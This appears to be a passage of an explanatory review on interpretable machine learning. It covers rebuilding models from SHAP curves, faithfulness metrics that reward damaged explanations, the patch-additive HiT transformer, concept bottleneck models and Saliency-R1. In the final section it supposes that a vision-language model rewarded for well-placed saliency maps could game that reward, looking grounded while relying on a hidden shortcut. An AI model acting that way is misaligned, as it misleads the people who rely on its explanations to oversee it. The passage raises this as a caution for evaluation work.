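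Even a short model isn't readable if nobody understands its features. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets. Of the ten most predictive features, they kept the five that people understood best. They report that classification performance remained high, but they judged the resulting explanations at face value and left testing with users to later work.

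### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) compare the two strategies more directly in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reason that if an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its features, we should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it.

The method uses SHAP to compute attributions for many cases, then averages them at each level of a feature to get one curve per feature. To predict a new case, it takes the value of each curve at that case's feature level and adds these values to a constant. Suppose a model's average predicted probability of diabetes is 0.35. If a new patient's value is +0.20 on the blood sugar curve and −0.05 on the age curve, the prediction is 0.50. This procedure fits only the constant to the outcomes, so a good prediction has to come from the explanation.

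They used 13 real datasets, eight of them with yes-or-no outcomes. The table shows the AUC for predicting those outcomes, which is the probability that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects are two other ways of drawing a curve for each feature. Partial dependence sets a feature to a given value in every case and averages the model's predictions.

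| Predictor | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |
| Guessing | 0.500 |

The additive model is interpretable by design and learns one smooth curve per feature. It trails the black boxes' average of 0.917 by 0.017, half the linear model's gap. The additive model's gap may be somewhat larger in practice, because the average covers four kinds of black box, including random forests and neural networks, and a user would pick the best one for each dataset.

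Selbæk and Hammer say their results provide some evidence against Rudin's position. The black box was the most accurate, and the SHAP curves showed nearly as much about the task as the additive model did. On this view, people can keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what the additive model would have shown them.

Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions between features, which no sum of separate curves can express. They prove that when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model, so whatever the summary misses must be interaction. Real features are rarely independent, and some of the gap could also come from imperfectly fitted curves. But if Selbæk and Hammer are right, the black box is more accurate because of interactions that the explanation omits, and the explanation describes roughly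 what the additive model could have done anyway.

For a multimodal network, that omission could leave out what matters most. An additive summary of the kettle network would miss the combination of words and voice that reveals sarcasm. An interpretable model could capture that combination by including a term for it, so the additive model's 0.900 isn't necessarily the limit for interpretable models.

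A good reconstruction also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Rudin describes how a model that uses race might quite accurately mimic one that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, because race is correlated with both. The imitation would still misrepresent how the original model makes its predictions.

In one control, Selbæk and Hammer drew curves without any explanation method, by averaging the black box's own predictions at each level of a feature. After software had rescaled the curves, their sum reproduced 78% of the variation in the black box's predictions, compared with 82% for SHAP. Selbæk and Hammer emphasise that the real explanations scored higher. But the control scored nearly as high using only which predictions go with which feature values, so a high score is weak evidence that an explanation identifies the features the model relied on.

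The average results also look a little better because Selbæk and Hammer left out one dataset. They did so because, for one kind of black box, the predictions rebuilt from partial dependence were far worse than always guessing the model's average.

### Scores that reward damaged explanations

Anyone who follows Breiman's advice needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Researchers use several scores for this, and a useful one should rate an intact explanation above a damaged one. Selbæk and Hammer tested several of these scores by deliberately damaging explanations. They added noise to the curves or shuffled the values along each curve, so that the effect of high blood sugar might be assigned to low blood sugar.

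| Score | Intact explanation rated higher, average | Intact explanation rated higher than shuffled one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness correlation | 98% | 100% |
| Rebuilding the predictions | 97% | 100% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 74% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 35% | 29% |
| Complexity | 32% | 28% |

The sparseness and complexity metrics give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features. Noise tends to inflate some feature's importance by chance, which makes the explanation more concentrated and improves its score. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, but benchmarks often list them beside metrics that are, so a reader could easily assume that a better score means a better explanation.

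Infidelity is the more surprising failure because it is supposed to test whether attributions match the model's response to changes in the input. It did well with heavy noise but usually scored the shuffled explanation above the intact one. Shuffling keeps the effects the same size but assigns them to the wrong feature values. Selbæk and Hammer think infidelity responds mainly to size. Their own test was no better than faithfulness correlation, and the experiment may favour their test slightly because they damaged the same curves that it uses to rebuild the predictions.

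### An image classifier that adds up patches

Photos have no named features for an additive model to add up, so *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) uses patches of the image instead. In an ordinary vision transformer, patches exchange information in every layer, but the paper's model, HiT (Hindered Transformer), processes each patch separately. A separate summary vector collects information from the patches through attention, and the network does not transform that vector in any other way before the final classification.

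Leaving out constants and the division into attention heads, the score for a class is

score = Σₗ Σₚ aₗₚ·cₗₚ

where aₗₚ is the attention weight on patch p in layer l, and cₗₚ is how strongly the patch's content in that layer supports the class. Adding up one patch's terms over all layers gives its attribution. The map is therefore part of the prediction itself, and its scores add up to the output.

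Even so, the map doesn't show how the score would change if a patch were removed. Removing a patch changes the attention weights of the others, though not their content scores. Suppose two patches have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and content scores of 2 and 1. They contribute 1.6 and 0.2, for a total score of 1.8. Without the first patch, the second gets all the attention and contributes 1, so the score falls by 0.8, not by the 1.6 that the first patch contributed.

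The table shows the percentage of images that HiT and other transformers classified correctly. "B" marks a larger version of a model and "S" a smaller one. ImageNet contains photos of many kinds of objects. In the other datasets, the models must tell apart similar birds, dog breeds or cars.

| Model | ImageNet | Birds | Dogs | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT3-B, standard | 83.6 | 84.9 | 94.0 | 92.8 |
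| HiT-B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| B-cos-B | 74.4 | – | – | – |
| DeiT3-S, standard | 81.4 | 83.1 | 90.6 | 93.0 |
| HiT-S | 71.4 | 76.1 | 80.3 | 85.2 |
| ProtoPFormer-S | – | 84.9 | 90.0 | 90.9 |

On ImageNet, HiT-B misclassifies 25.0% of images and DeiT3-B misclassifies 16.4%, so HiT-B makes about 50% more errors. Jeanneret and colleagues consider this a reasonable loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability. It might be for some uses, but it is far larger than the loss from using readable models in the tabular studies. B-cos, which condenses the network's computation for each image into a single linear function, loses about as much accuracy as HiT.

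Some of the difference may be due to training. Doubling the number of passes through the data raised HiT-S's accuracy from 69.3% to 71.4%, and Jeanneret and colleagues believe HiT hadn't finished improving. But much of the difference comes from the restriction itself, as they showed by relaxing it. The HiT models in the table average neighbouring patches in the deeper layers. Without this averaging, HiT-B's accuracy falls from 75.0% to 71.5%, while its maps become more precise. In another version, replacing the averaging with a small convolution, which lets neighbouring patches mix more freely, raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9% but made the patches' contributions harder to separate. These experiments come closer to demonstrating a trade-off than Breiman's comparison of single trees with whole forests, because they loosen a single restriction within one network design.

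ProtoPFormer seems to avoid the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. It is more accurate than the standard model of its size on birds, nearly as accurate on dogs and two points less accurate on cars, although these results come from its developers. It belongs to a family of networks that compare parts of an image with typical parts from the training images. Such a network's explanation for the label "sparrow" might be that the bird's throat resembles that of a sparrow in the training images. Rudin cites earlier networks of this kind as evidence that interpretable vision models can be about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on.

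ProtoPFormer lets patches exchange information before it compares them with the prototypes, so the patch that resembles a sparrow's throat may contain evidence from the wings or the background. HiT prevents most of this mixing but loses more accuracy than ProtoPFormer. How much accuracy an interpretable model loses therefore depends on how strict a guarantee people want that the evidence attributed to a patch comes from that patch.

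Although HiT's accuracy is lower, its own maps are better than those post-hoc methods produce for it. On ImageNet, they had an insertion score of 0.57, compared with 0.49 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 for a version of attention rollout. The maps show where the evidence was but, as Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge, not which features HiT used there. A reader would have the same problem as the participants who saw a fox's ear highlighted and couldn't tell what about the ear had mattered.

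### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a few properties that people have names for, then predicts from those alone, so readers can see what evidence each prediction is based on. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) studied one that predicts the emotions in film music.

A neural network uses the spectrogram of a ten-second music clip to rate seven properties, such as melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity. It learns to do this from musicians' ratings of 5,000 clips. A weighted sum of the seven ratings then predicts each of eight emotion ratings, such as sadness and tension. Suppose, ignoring the other five properties, tension is 2 + 0.5 × dissonance − 0.3 × melodiousness. A clip with a dissonance of 8 and a melodiousness of 3 would get 2 + 4 − 0.9 = 5.1, and a listener could object that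 the music isn't that dissonant.

The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the network that estimates dissonance from a spectrogram is as opaque as any other. Because the model is trained to predict the concepts and the emotions together, the number labelled "dissonance" could also come to measure whatever helps to predict tension. The method requires human ratings of the concepts as well, and musicians had to rate far more clips for these than the 360 in the emotion dataset.

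Hoedt and colleagues tested how well the model withstands tiny changes to its inputs, designed to push its predictions as far as possible from the correct ratings. The concept model was substantially more robust than a black box. It was about as robust as black boxes trained on altered inputs, and it took less computation to train. The researchers also included a network with the same narrow layer of seven numbers but no training on musicians' ratings, to check that the concepts and not the layer made the difference.

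Comparing accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't show this kind of benefit. A black box that relies on faint patterns listeners can't hear may score higher on clean recordings but do worse once those patterns change. In that case, whether the readable model is less accurate depends on the recordings it is used on.

### Readable models with several modalities

The accuracy a multimodal network loses by having an interpretable structure depends on how much its task requires the modalities to interact. Hessel and Lee's results give a rough idea of how much a strictly additive network would lose. Removing all interaction between text and image cut LXMERT's accuracy sharply on questions about photos but hardly changed it on most of the tasks with social media posts. A network trained from the start to add up the separate effects of text and image might do better than one that had its interactions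 removed afterwards. But it could hardly answer questions about photos well, since the question determines which part of the photo matters.

Using named concepts could preserve some interactions and keep the model readable. For the kettle reviews, one network could estimate from the transcript how much praise the words contain (w), and another could estimate from the soundtrack how weary the voice is (v). The formula −2w + v + 4wv would then combine these into a complaint score. This formula is as accurate as the original example and short enough to check by hand.

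Rajaram and Manchanda also kept the modalities separate, but they trained each network to predict the final outcome. For the kettle reviews, a text network trained that way would not show whether the words were praise. A network that outputs this directly keeps the information the formula needs. Separate networks can therefore preserve the interaction between modalities if someone knows in advance which concepts will matter. That is plausible for kettle reviews, but nobody could list all the concepts for a model that has to answer any question about any picture.

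### Training a model to produce better maps

Developers can also leave a model's structure unchanged and train it to produce saliency maps that look right. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Saliency-R1* with Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model they trained to write out its reasoning before it answers.

Their maps estimate how much each image patch contributes to the answer through the reasoning. The method multiplies the attention weights from image to reasoning by those from reasoning to answer, then uses the result to weight each patch's direct effect on the scores of the answer's words. It discards negative contributions. Because the method needs no extra run of the model, it adds little enough computation to be used during training.

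Boxes marked the part of the image needed to answer each of 8,080 questions. The model wrote eight responses to each question and received a reward for each response. Part of the reward was for a correct answer in the right format, and part was the share of the map that fell inside the box. If 3 of the map's 10 points were inside the box, that part of the reward would be 0.3. Training then made responses with above-average rewards more likely.

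The 7-billion-parameter version improved on nine of ten benchmarks. Its score rose from 84.0% to 88.2% on chart questions and from 88.2% to 94.3% on science questions. Its score fell from 82.8% to 81.8% on the tenth, a general test called MMBench. The map's brightest point was inside the box for 38.6% of questions, up from 24.5%.

Not all of this was due to the maps. The model had also trained on about 273,000 examples of written reasoning and practised on the new questions. A comparison version got the same kind of training without the reward for maps, and the brightest point on its map already fell inside the box 32.6% of the time. The reward for maps added only about 1.5% to average performance on nine benchmarks, but better-placed maps didn't reduce accuracy, at least for this model. Zhu and colleagues also saw accuracy rise when they trained their visual grounder towards maps from another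 model.

Neither result shows that the model became more interpretable. The reward measures plausibility, meaning whether a map agrees with the boxes people drew. Gong and colleagues also tested faithfulness, and their maps did well against other methods in deletion tests, but they ran those tests on the original 3-billion-parameter model, not the trained one. Training a model on its maps can change how faithful they are, because the method counts only some of the routes from the image to the answer. The model could earn the reward by sending more information from the box along those routes while still relying on a shortcut elsewhere in the picture. Ruling this out would require repeating the deletion tests on the trained model, with random regions for comparison.
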